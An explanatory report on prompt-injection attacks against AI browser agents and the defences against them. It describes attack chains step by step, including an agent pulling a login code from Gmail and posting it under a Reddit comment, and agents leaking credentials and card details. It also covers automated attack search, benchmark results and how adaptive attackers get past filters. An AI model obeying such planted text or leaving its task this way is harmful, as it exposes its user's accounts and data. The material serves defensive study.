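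Allow-lists usually need to include more than the site the user had in mind. Meng and colleagues' example for Amazon also admits Amazon's advertising domain and servers that supply images. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using a list to record which site owners are honest enough for their defence's guarantees to hold. A dishonest reviewer can still post on an honest owner's site, so neither kind of list makes the text on an approved site safe for an agent to follow.

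### A comment and the button beside it

In the delete attack, Eve's comment and the "delete" button both come from the forum. If c is the comment and b is the button, then

o(c) = o(b)

and a rule that considers only the origin has to treat them alike. The forum belongs in Chrome's read-writable set because Alice wants the agent to work there. It belongs on the allow-list for the same reason, and she has to be signed in to moderate. SOPGuard doesn't ask about data that stays within one origin. It would therefore also let an agent copy Alice's card details from her account page on shopping.com into a reply to Eve's review.

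Villa and Tan argue that domains are too coarse a unit for this reason. Webmail is especially awkward because anyone can send Alice an email, and it appears on the same origin as the buttons for forwarding and deleting her other messages. Blocking shopping.com from her mail does not stop an instruction that arrives in her inbox.

Chrome also has a check that doesn't depend on origins. After the main model chooses an action, a second model, the *User Alignment Critic*, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It can reject the action and make the main model plan again. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so Eve can't give it instructions directly.

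The critic's usefulness depends on the task. If Alice asked for a summary of the discussion, the critic has good reason to reject a deletion. If she asked the agent to remove spam, deletion is part of the task, and deciding whether a post is spam requires reading it. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model, but says its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions.

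Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, can distinguish actions within one site by checking HTTP requests, the messages in which a browser asks a server for a page or submits data to it. A click at certain coordinates could mean almost anything, but a request to the address where a shop accepts orders has a definite meaning. The system works as follows:

1. The site's developers publish an *agent sitemap*, which matches requests to named actions such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder.
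2. The developers or another trusted party write rules that allow an action, deny it or set a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model reads the user's request and selects the sites and the smallest set of rules that the task needs. It doesn't see any web pages at this stage.
4. The user reviews the selection and confirms it.
5. A Chrome extension checks each request from the agent's browser against the chosen rules.

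Alice's bow-tie errand needs rules that let the agent view the cart and place an order. It doesn't require changing her password or replying to a review, so the extension would block both requests, even though the buttons for them share an origin with "Add to cart". Conditions on an action have to be precise, because a rule that allows orders under $50 would also allow two orders of $49. ceLLMate can therefore count how many times the agent has used a permission.

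In Meng and colleagues' tests, the rules blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and increased waiting time by 7.25 to 15%. In a separate test, leading language models selected suitable rules with more than 94% accuracy. The system refuses vague requests. For example, "Purchase a coffee maker" doesn't name a shop, so the agent gets no permissions until the user is more specific.

The main obstacle is that someone has to write a sitemap for every site and update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 of GitLab's project functions. They think developers would do this work to protect their users, and they compare it to writing documentation for a programming interface. Iqbal is less optimistic about relying on websites, because many have been slow to adopt even Content Security Policy or have set it up incompletely. If a sitemap leaves out an action, ceLLMate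 gives no additional protection against it, so an overlooked "delete" function would still be available to Eve.

Even a complete sitemap wouldn't prevent every misuse of a permitted action. ceLLMate checks whether a request is allowed but doesn't track what led the agent to make it. If Alice asks her agent to remove spam from the forum, the rules must allow deletion, and Eve's comment can still influence which post the agent deletes. If Alice asks her agent to buy the tie and then write a review, it could put her card number in the review unless another rule checks the text before the browser sends it.

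## What have researchers made deployed agents do with a post?

The attacks on Alice are illustrations, but researchers have tried similar ones on agents that people could install or subscribe to. The most direct evidence is three tests published in 2025. In each, a comment or post got an agent to act against its user. Sometimes the attacker needed only the comment, and sometimes the attacker also ran a website, a server or a video meeting. Most of the serious outcomes also depended on access the user had already given the agent.

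### Comments on a city guide

Shapira and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University, built a website about European cities called City-Explorer, where logged-in visitors could leave comments containing text or images. They posted comments as an attacker would, then gave each agent a harmless task, such as summarising the page. They owned the site but attacked only through the comment form, so the tests represent an attacker who doesn't control the site. However, the comments didn't have to get past moderators at someone else's site.

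The four agents covered all three deployments. One, Do Browser, is an extension, and another, Browser Use, starts a fresh local browser. OpenOperator, an open-source template from Browserbase, and OpenAI's now-retired Operator both ran remotely. Of those two, only Operator could stay signed in between tasks.

Do Browser had the most access, and its tests had the worst outcomes. In one test, a comment claimed that joining a video meeting would lead to a better summary. The agent joined the attacker's Google Meet call with the user's camera and microphone on, and gave the better summary as its reason. In another test, the agent went to a Facebook login form that the browser had filled in with saved credentials. It changed the password field to make the characters readable and sent the credentials to the attacker's server. It also posted a false confession of theft to Twitter from a test account.

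Browser Use could open local files, though it had no saved sessions to exploit. After reading a comment, it opened the computer's hosts file, which matches machine names to network addresses, and submitted the contents to a site the attacker controlled. The hosts file rarely contains secrets, but the same access could expose files that do.

OpenOperator had no sessions or local files. The researchers uploaded an image with an instruction to keep refreshing the page until more content appeared. The agent did so for several minutes and then crashed.

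A comment disguised as a notice about outdated content led Operator to leave City-Explorer for the BBC's website. Another comment described the page's visible text as a layout test, and Operator then gave the user a summary about New York City instead of the page's real content. Neither attack required Operator to submit anything, and it didn't stop to ask the user.

Operator was more careful about submitting content. It posted the embarrassing comment described earlier after the user had told it to finish the job alone, and that wording made it much easier to manipulate. The attacker can't control how the user words the request, so this attack partly depended on luck. When the attack worked, Operator treated posting the comment as part of the summary task and did not warn of a possible injection.

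These cases show only that the attacks were possible. To measure how often they worked, Shapira and colleagues ran Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of model and attack goal. Attacks that stopped the agent from working or sent it to another site succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials. Attacks that made it copy files or post on social media succeeded in 80 to 100%.

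These success rates are uncertain because each comes from only 20 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 16 successes out of 20 is about 56% to 94%. The more complex attacks sometimes needed slight rewording to work on a different model. An attacker who can test on the target model could expect rates like these, but one who has to guess which model it is might do worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

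The latest version of *Mind the Web* adds a way to generate the injected text automatically. According to its abstract, a three-stage process trains a generator model without human labelling or live agents. The researchers tested the generator on five agents and report success in over 80% of attempts, including for goals, websites and models that were not used in training. An attacker with such a tool would need less skill and less testing beforehand. But the figure combines different goals, so it doesn't show how often the most harmful ones succeeded.

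### What the agent must already have

Shapira and colleagues sort the attacks by *payload*, which is what the injected text tries to make the agent do. The nine payloads differ in what they require before the agent reads the comment.

| Payload | What must already be in place | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the camera or microphone | Browser permission for the camera or microphone | Do Browser |
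| Extract personal information | A signed-in session, stored credentials or valid cookies | None |
| Steal credentials | Saved credentials that the browser fills in, or a signed-in session that allows a password reset | Do Browser |
| Copy local files | Access to the file system | Browser Use |
| Act as the user | A signed-in session, stored credentials or valid cookies | Do Browser, Operator |
| Abandon the task | Nothing | None |
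| Repeat an action endlessly | Nothing | OpenOperator |
| Go to a site the attacker chooses | Nothing | Operator |
| Give the user false content | Nothing | Operator |

The abstract of *Mind the Web* describes the attack as requiring only the ability to post on public websites. Posting is all Eve has to do, and Alice doesn't have to do anything after the agent starts. But five of the nine payloads depend on access that Alice has already given, such as a signed-in session or camera permission. If the agent has no sessions, permissions or files, the same comment can still waste time, send the agent elsewhere or make it give Alice a wrong answer, which could lead her to book an expensive flight.

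One way to see what the experiments measured is to split the chance of harm from a given comment into three factors:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(access | read) × P(act | read, access)

A comment compromises an agent only if the agent reads it, has the access that the instruction needs, and carries out the instruction. Shapira and colleagues sent their agents straight to the page and arranged any necessary access, so their success rates of 80 to 100% estimate only how often an agent carries out the instruction once the first two conditions are met.

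In ordinary use, the second factor, the share of agents with the access a payload needs, varies a lot between payloads. It is 1 for the four that need no special access. For payloads that need a signed-in account, it may be high among people who use an extension in their everyday browser, since working in existing accounts is a main reason to install one. It is probably much lower for payloads that need local files, which an extension can read only if the user allows it. If a tenth of the agents that read a comment had the necessary access and 80% of those followed the comment's instructions, the attack would succeed against 8% of the agents that read it. That is far below the laboratory figure, but still a serious risk on a busy page.

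The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and to the makers of the other three agents before submitting the paper. Browser Use's developers replied that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted domains and accounts with limited privileges.

### A Reddit comment and a login code

The makers of the Brave browser found a case in which the comment was all the attacker needed. Brave was developing an agent of its own and was comparing it with competitors, including Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe what happened when a Comet user opened a Reddit post and clicked the button that summarises the current page. A comment under the post contained an injected instruction, and Comet took the following steps:

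1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the user's email address there.
2. It went to a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address, where the user's existing sign-in did not apply, and began to log in with that email address. This made Perplexity send a one-time code to the user's mailbox.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the attacker's comment on Reddit with the email address and the code.

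With both of these, the attacker could log in to the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after clicking the button.

The attacker had no website or server and used the same Reddit thread to give the instruction and to receive the stolen information, much as Eve does with her review. The code didn't exist when the user clicked the button. Comet caused Perplexity to send it and then collected it from the user's Gmail, though nothing in the user's request called for opening Gmail. In the payload table's terms, the attack relied on signed-in sessions, which a person who uses Comet as an everyday browser could easily have.

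The attacker also hid the comment without controlling Reddit's code. Reddit lets users put text behind a *spoiler tag*, which covers it until a reader clicks, but Comet received the covered text anyway. The tag worked much like a hidden page element, and it makes a human reader less likely to notice and report the comment.

Chaikin and Sahib describe one working demonstration and give no success rate. Their employer, Brave, competes with Perplexity, but Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability, so Brave's account isn't the only evidence for it.

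Perplexity struggled to fix the vulnerability. Brave reported it on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later, which Brave tested the next day and found incomplete. The vulnerability appeared to be gone on 13 August, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

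Perplexity later developed a more general defence, called BrowseSafe. According to The Decoder, it treats whatever the agent's web tools return as untrustworthy. A fast classifier checks the content, a larger language model examines the cases the classifier is unsure about, and Perplexity uses borderline cases to retrain the system. Perplexity has released the detection model and its benchmark publicly. For Comet itself, the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their published safety information hosted at MIT, lists a programme for reporting vulnerabilities but no third-party testing.

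Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* describes other ways to attack Comet, a family of vulnerabilities that the security firm calls PleaseFix. The post's title presents the danger as a choice between accepting a meeting and handing local files to an attacker. The consequences also included compromised sessions and credentials. Zenity worked with Perplexity on the disclosure. A meeting request is closer to an email than to a public comment, because the attacker has to send it to somebody. The attack therefore supports the wider point about strangers' text but is weaker evidence about posts on public pages.

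### When the post is only a lure

An attacker can also use a post to send the agent to a page the attacker owns. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts that contained a short instruction and a link, and put the more harmful instructions on the linked website. This leaves less on Reddit for moderators to notice and ban. They also expected the agent to be less suspicious of a site it had reached from a familiar platform.

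The researchers attacked two commercial agents. *MultiOn* had a Chrome extension with access to the user's accounts. Anthropic's *Computer Use*, introduced in October 2024, lets a model operate a computer. MultiOn went offline before the researchers started counting successes, so all the success rates below are for an early version of Computer Use and are now out of date.

The main test used an invented refrigerator. The researchers registered a domain and built a product site with specifications, a privacy notice and a form for credit card details. They had Google index the site and wrote several Reddit posts about the refrigerator. They picked an obscure product so that agents working for real shoppers wouldn't come across the posts.

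The agent had a card number and an address in its system prompt. It gave this information to the malicious site in all 10 trials when it arrived through the Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the site's link directly.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials suggest a true success rate of at least 69%, and none in ten suggests a rate of at most 31%.

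Li and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because agents trust established platforms. The experiment doesn't fully show this, because the two conditions differed in more than the platform. Agents that came from Reddit had also read the post's instruction to visit the site and complete the user's request there, which agents given only the link had not seen. That instruction could explain the result even if the agents gave Reddit no special trust. A third condition, with the same post on an unknown website, would help separate the two explanations.

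Another result gives some support to the idea that the instruction was important. The researchers varied the posts by adding images, changing the wording and using different Reddit communities, including one they had created for the product. The plainest posts, which contained only text telling the agent to visit the site, with little justification, worked best. If a convincing appearance had been decisive, the more elaborate posts should have worked better. All the variants were on Reddit, however, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the platform contributed.

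Li and colleagues used the same arrangement for two other attacks. In the first, the post directed the agent to a program that supposedly provided a VPN, a service that routes a user's internet traffic through another server. The researchers deliberately made the download site suspicious to test whether the agent would notice. Computer Use downloaded the file and ran it in all 10 trials. The file ran inside an isolated Linux environment, which limited what a real virus could have done to the user's computer.

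The second attack made the agent send a fraudulent request for money from the user's Gmail account to a relative. It succeeded in all 10 trials, five for each of two messages. Computer Use couldn't start from a browser that was already signed in, so the researchers assumed that the user had put their login details in the system prompt, which few careful users would do. MultiOn's extension would have made the assumption unnecessary, but the researchers could no longer test it.

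In these attacks a post alone was not enough. The attacker also needed a web page of their own, but anybody can register a domain and publish one. An attacker needs no prior access to redirect an agent, and once the agent follows a link to the attacker's page, the attacker controls everything it sees there. Redirection therefore deserves more attention than its place in the payload table might suggest, even though being sent to the BBC is harmless in itself.

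An attacker's page may not need injected instructions. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve recent language models in three harnesses on generated malicious sites with hundreds of page types and visual styles. The sites used no hidden text or prompt injection, yet they could still get agents to hand over sensitive data, sometimes with just a simple form. Li and colleagues' result of none in ten for a direct visit is therefore specific to their site and agent.

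Li and colleagues also provide some evidence about the first factor in the formula, the chance that an agent reads the post. Their counts start once the agent has opened the post, but they also checked the complete sequence from the user's request onwards. They didn't measure how often an agent with a common request would find a malicious post, which would have meant filling popular forums with such posts.

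Another of their experiments suggests that the right wording can help a document get selected. They placed one false document in a test database of more than 10,000 chemical recipes and labelled its method as the most efficient. PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from scientific literature, retrieved it in all 100 trials when asked for the best method. The database was artificial, and public search engines also rank pages by other signals, so a post with the same claim might never reach the top of real search results.

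### Products tested in 2026

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack on six browser agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension, that the security company LayerX reported in June 2026. LayerX made a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as a false sum. Once an agent had accepted that wrong answers were correct within the game, it followed instructions on the page to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected the agent to the user's work repository on GitHub, where it copied what appeared to be login credentials.

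All six agents completed the theft, and none identified it as a violation of their rules. The supposed credentials were a harmless text file that LayerX had planted for the test. The reported demonstration shows only one kind of data theft, from a site where the user was signed in, although LayerX's summary claims that the method lets an attacker make an AI browser execute any instruction.

The attacker needed their own page here, because a commenter can't easily provide a puzzle that responds to answers or an address that redirects to another site. LayerX said injected text could create the same false context, which would let a poster use the method, but the reported test didn't try that. A post could also link to the puzzle, as in Li and colleagues' attacks, but the agent would first have to follow the link.

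According to Mascellino, LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas, while Perplexity had closed the report without acting. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX said the fix didn't work. The makers of the three smaller products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not reply. These accounts all come from LayerX, which sells protection against such risks.

A July finding concerned only the Claude extension and involved a different sort of attacker, another extension in the user's browser. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found a way for any other extension to control the Claude extension. The Claude extension waited for a click before it ran one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had clicked. Another extension could fake a click with six lines of code and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and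 Calendar.

Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had set Claude to act without asking. But the attacker must first get a malicious extension into the user's browser, so a Reddit comment or a website can't exploit the flaw directly. Constantin presents it and three other July attacks as examples of one underlying weakness. All four may involve agents with too much access, but this one didn't depend on a model mistaking a stranger's text for an instruction. An ordinary program accepted a fake click, and its developers could fix that by adding a standard check to the code.

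Wang and colleagues' test on Atlas is still the closest that 2026 research has come to testing a post on a commercial product. OpenAI closed Atlas less than seven weeks after Mascellino reported LayerX's findings, so neither that result nor the June fix applies to a product people can still use. Comet and the Claude extension are still available. LayerX tested six tools, but not OpenAI's Chrome extension.

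## How well do trained models, filters and confirmation prompts hold up?

Developers of web agents rely mainly on defences that work only if a model, a filter or the user recognises the attack. They train the model to disregard instructions it finds on a page, run a filter over the page, have a second model check each action, or ask the user to approve it. These defences stop many attacks, but published estimates of how many vary widely, partly because researchers have measured different things.

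### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues (2025), is one of the few benchmarks in which the attacker can only post. It runs working copies of a Reddit-style forum and of GitLab, plants a malicious post or issue, and gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it past the planted text. It then records whether the agent starts to follow the injected instruction and whether it completes the attacker's goal.

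Agents started to follow the attacker's instruction in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence" because agents often tried to do what the attacker wanted and failed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so neither range describes current agents.

The gap between accepting an injected instruction and completing the attack is likely to shrink as agents improve. Suppose an agent accepts an injected instruction 86% of the time, and the attacker's goal takes five more steps. If the agent manages each step with probability 0.7, it completes the attack in 0.86 × 0.7⁵, or about 14%, of cases. An agent that accepts the instruction equally often but is better at using websites, managing each step with probability 0.95, completes the attack in about 67% of cases.

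A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome it measures. For example, Liu and colleagues list a rate of up to 97.6% for WASP but don't say whether it counts attacks that began or only those that finished.

### Searching for attacks automatically

*WASP* tests each attack only once, using a page, position and wording chosen by hand. Syros, Rose and colleagues at Northeastern University and Mozilla argue in *MUZZLE* that this misses what a persistent attacker could do. Their system uses several cooperating language-model agents to find attacks on a web agent without human help. It works in a sandbox of connected web applications that the researchers can reset after each run.

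MUZZLE first runs the target agent on an ordinary task and on the attacker's task, and records the agent's exchanges with its model, its clicks and the parts of each page it used. One component condenses these records, and another ranks the page elements by how prominent they were to the agent. MUZZLE then puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked element, runs the agent again and records its reasoning when it reaches that element. A further component uses that reasoning to write and revise the injected text. Finally, MUZZLE runs the whole attack from the start while a judge model decides whether it succeeded. If the attack fails, MUZZLE tries another place or another text.

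MUZZLE found 44 attacks in tests covering four web applications, ten attacker goals, three language models and two harnesses. They include three that start in one application and finish in another, and a phishing scenario designed for agents. MUZZLE could keep trying during its search, so the total doesn't show how often a single attempt works.

The search also needs more than a forum account. The attacker runs a copy of the agent, reads the traffic between it and its model, and may also host a website. An agent that runs in its developer's data centre would not expose that traffic. But publishing the finished text takes only an ordinary user's privileges, so someone who can install the agent at home can do the difficult search there without moderators seeing the failed attempts.

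### What the developers report

Model developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes it as more resistant than its predecessor. Opus 5's browser results are therefore a reasonable guide to the newer model, though perhaps a slightly pessimistic one.

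The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 3.70% of attacks on Opus 5 in the browser succeeded without added safeguards. With Anthropic's "auto mode" switched on, none succeeded across 129 scenarios. Auto mode adds probes that look for injections in what the model reads, and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before the harness carries them out.

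The result of zero in 129 led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, if the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that agents will meet. This assumption doesn't hold for real attackers, because they look for attacks that the test left out.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan supplied a second test of 1,810 attacks collected in its public "arena". An attacker allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. This test covers coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces,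 so it doesn't measure browsing alone.

Gray Swan's attacks provide something close to an independent check, although the model developers publish the results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes another comparison on the firm's benchmark, which included models from several companies. VentureBeat reported older results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published figures for Opus 4.5 in a post about its browser defences. The results cover a wide range:

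| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser use, adaptive attacker | Individual attacks | 8.0%; 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | Any success in 200 attempts | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
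| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per query to the model | 0.21% | OpenAI |

### Why the figures differ

GPT-5.6 Sol has two results for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, 20.0% and 27.0%. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be compared directly, because the sets of attacks were different and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it launched. Sol allows a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the set where Sol had 20.0%, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's on the set where Sol had 27.0%. This suggests that Opus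 5 is harder to redirect, but the ratios might change with a third set of attacks.

Changing the attacker can reverse a ranking of models by robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's success rates against the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Sol the weakest. In the comparison that Schneier quotes, Sol is the most robust of the three.

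A model's resistance to attack also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards, but in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5, released this month, as less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use. An average over coding and browsing can therefore make a model look safer than it would be as a web agent that works from screenshots.

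One of OpenAI's alignment tests more closely resembles an attack through a stranger's post, although OpenAI designed it to study how agents influence each other. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. OpenAI reports that Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate the risk in ordinary use. But Sol failed under 4% of GPT-Red's indirect tests, and a reader who knew only that figure would have had little reason to expect so many failures on the message board.

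The unit of counting also varies. Opus 5's 3.70% is probably a share of individual attempts, since four of the 129 scenarios would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. The zero beside it refers to whole scenarios. None of these rates is the probability that a user will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's.

### One per cent, many times over

Opus 4.5's browser figure of 1.4% became widely known as 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. A rate that low can still matter, as it did with the 500 agents that read Eve's review. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

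1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If 10,000 agents read a post and each has a 1% chance of following it, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent, because expectations always add.

The calculated 63% assumes that attempts are independent, and the published results don't fit that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The results for Opus 4.6 are even further from the formula's prediction. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have produced a success,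 but the attacks failed in over a fifth of cases.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If p varies between scenarios, the average chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where E is the average over scenarios. This is never larger than the value the first formula gives for the average p. In an extreme case, attacks always work in 1% of scenarios and never work in the rest. The average p is still 1%, but making 100 attempts in each scenario produces a success in only 1% of them, because repeating an attack never changes the outcome.

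Eve's attempts are not independent, because the agents that read her review see the same words and many run on the same model. If 10,000 visits were independent, the number of successes would almost always fall between 70 and 130. Instead, her text may fail nearly every time on the shared model, or it may work on thousands of agents before the developer reacts. She can also improve her odds by testing drafts on her own account and publishing only one that has worked. The average success rate over all drafts would then understate the danger of the one she posts.

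### Training the model to ignore instructions

Adversarial training, which uses attacks as training material, is the main way developers have reduced these rates. An attacker produces injections, the model tries to do its task despite them, and training changes the model to make it fail less often. The aim can be written as

min over θ of E[ max over a of L(θ, task, a) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, a for an attack, and L for the loss, which is high if the model obeys the attack or fails the task. The inner maximum calls for the worst possible attack. Nobody can search every possible text, so training uses the best attacks that the chosen attacker can find.

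OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play to act as the attacker, then trained Astra against it. The training also has to preserve Astra's ability to do legitimate work, because ordinary pages contain many instructions. A shop may ask for a postcode before it shows delivery dates, and an agent that ignored every request on a page couldn't order Alice's tie.

Between Sol and Astra, GPT-Red's success rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. But OpenAI measured this with the same kind of attacker it had used in training. On Gray Swan's attacks, which people outside OpenAI had collected, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The two tests count different things, so the factors are only roughly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if part of the training taught Astra to resist GPT-Red in particular. For its jailbreak tests, in which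 the user is the attacker, OpenAI generated half of the fixed prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, which makes it easier to tell general resistance from familiarity with the training attacker.

Anthropic's models have also quickly become much harder to redirect. In the same Gray Swan comparison, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that, among its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most at resisting injection in coding, computer use and browser use. Results from attackers that adapt weaken Ye and colleagues' worry that models only remember known attack patterns, but they don't remove it, because adaptive attackers in a test still search in the ways their makers thought of.

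In December 2025, when its Atlas browser was still on sale, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, as The Decoder notes in its report on Opus 5. Astra's results, which came nine months later, are better than anything OpenAI had then, but they are consistent with that statement because some attacks still work even at 0.21%.

### Detectors that read the page first

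A detector is a separate program that checks text or images for injections before the agent acts on them. If it flags something, the harness can remove the suspicious passage or leave the site. WAInjectBench, from Liu and colleagues, tests twelve detectors on material from published attacks on web agents and on harmless comments, emails, captions and page text. For each detector, it measures the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless items wrongly flagged.

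The 84 malicious comments and issues from WASP are the most relevant to Eve. Of the five individual text detectors, PromptArmor caught 61% of these texts and the other four caught none. PromptArmor prompts a capable language model, here GPT-4o from 2024, to judge whether a text contains a malicious instruction. The other four include small classifiers trained on other kinds of prompt injection. With only 84 examples, the 95% interval for PromptArmor's detection rate is about 50% to 71%.

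Detection worked better with screenshots. When GPT-4o looked at a screenshot of the whole page, it flagged 93% of those with a WASP attack and only 0.3% of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because the added comment visibly changes the page, which gives an image detector more to detect. If so, the result may not carry over to a normal discussion thread, where one more comment changes the page very little.

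Detectors depended heavily on explicit commands, and caught between 0 and 8% of texts that influenced an agent without giving it an instruction. A simple classifier trained on WASP examples caught 90% of the other WASP examples but none from any other attack. A detector can therefore score very well on a test that resembles its training data and still miss almost all other attacks.

False alarms add up over a page. Running all five text detectors and raising an alarm if any of them objected wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments. The pages in the benchmark had an average of 6.717 comments or similar segments, so Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm on a harmless page at

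1 − (1 − 0.0248)⁶·⁷¹⁷ ≈ 15.5%

PromptArmor alone wrongly flagged 0.25% of comments. By the same calculation, it would raise a false alarm on about 2% of these pages and 22% of pages with 100 comments. The formula assumes that errors on different comments are independent, which may be no more accurate here than it was for attacks.

When attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose one comment in 10,000 is malicious. Among 10,000 comments, PromptArmor would on average catch 0.6 attacks and raise 25 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be wrong. These false alarms do little harm if the harness leaves out flagged comments without alerting Alice, because she can choose a tie without a few of the reviews. They become a serious problem if each one stops the task or sends her a warning, since she would soon learn to ignore alarms.

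In BrowseSafe, Perplexity's two-stage detector for Comet, the larger model never checks a text that the fast classifier confidently accepts, so it can't catch the classifier's confident mistakes. Retraining on borderline cases leaves these texts out too. Because the detector is public, outsiders can find its mistakes, but attackers can also test their texts on it before posting them.

Commercial safeguards that combine several checks have done much better than most of the detectors in WAInjectBench. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Older safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, reducing the success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards helped weaker models by a similar proportion, and Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 12.0% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that filtering can add a lot of protection beyond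 what training provides. But a filter that stops most individual attacks may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. In the graphical tests of Opus 4.6, the attacker still succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases with safeguards on.

### When the attacker studies the defence

WAInjectBench tested most detectors on attacks that were not designed to evade them. In one modest exception, Liu and colleagues reworded the WASP texts to remove explicit instructions, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The starting figure is somewhat uncertain because PromptArmor's rate on WASP in the main test was 61%. The rewording test measured only detection, and an agent might also have been less likely to act on the reworded texts.

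In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, covering twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These were research defences, some of them for chatbots, so the result doesn't give a success rate for attacks on current web agents. It does show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

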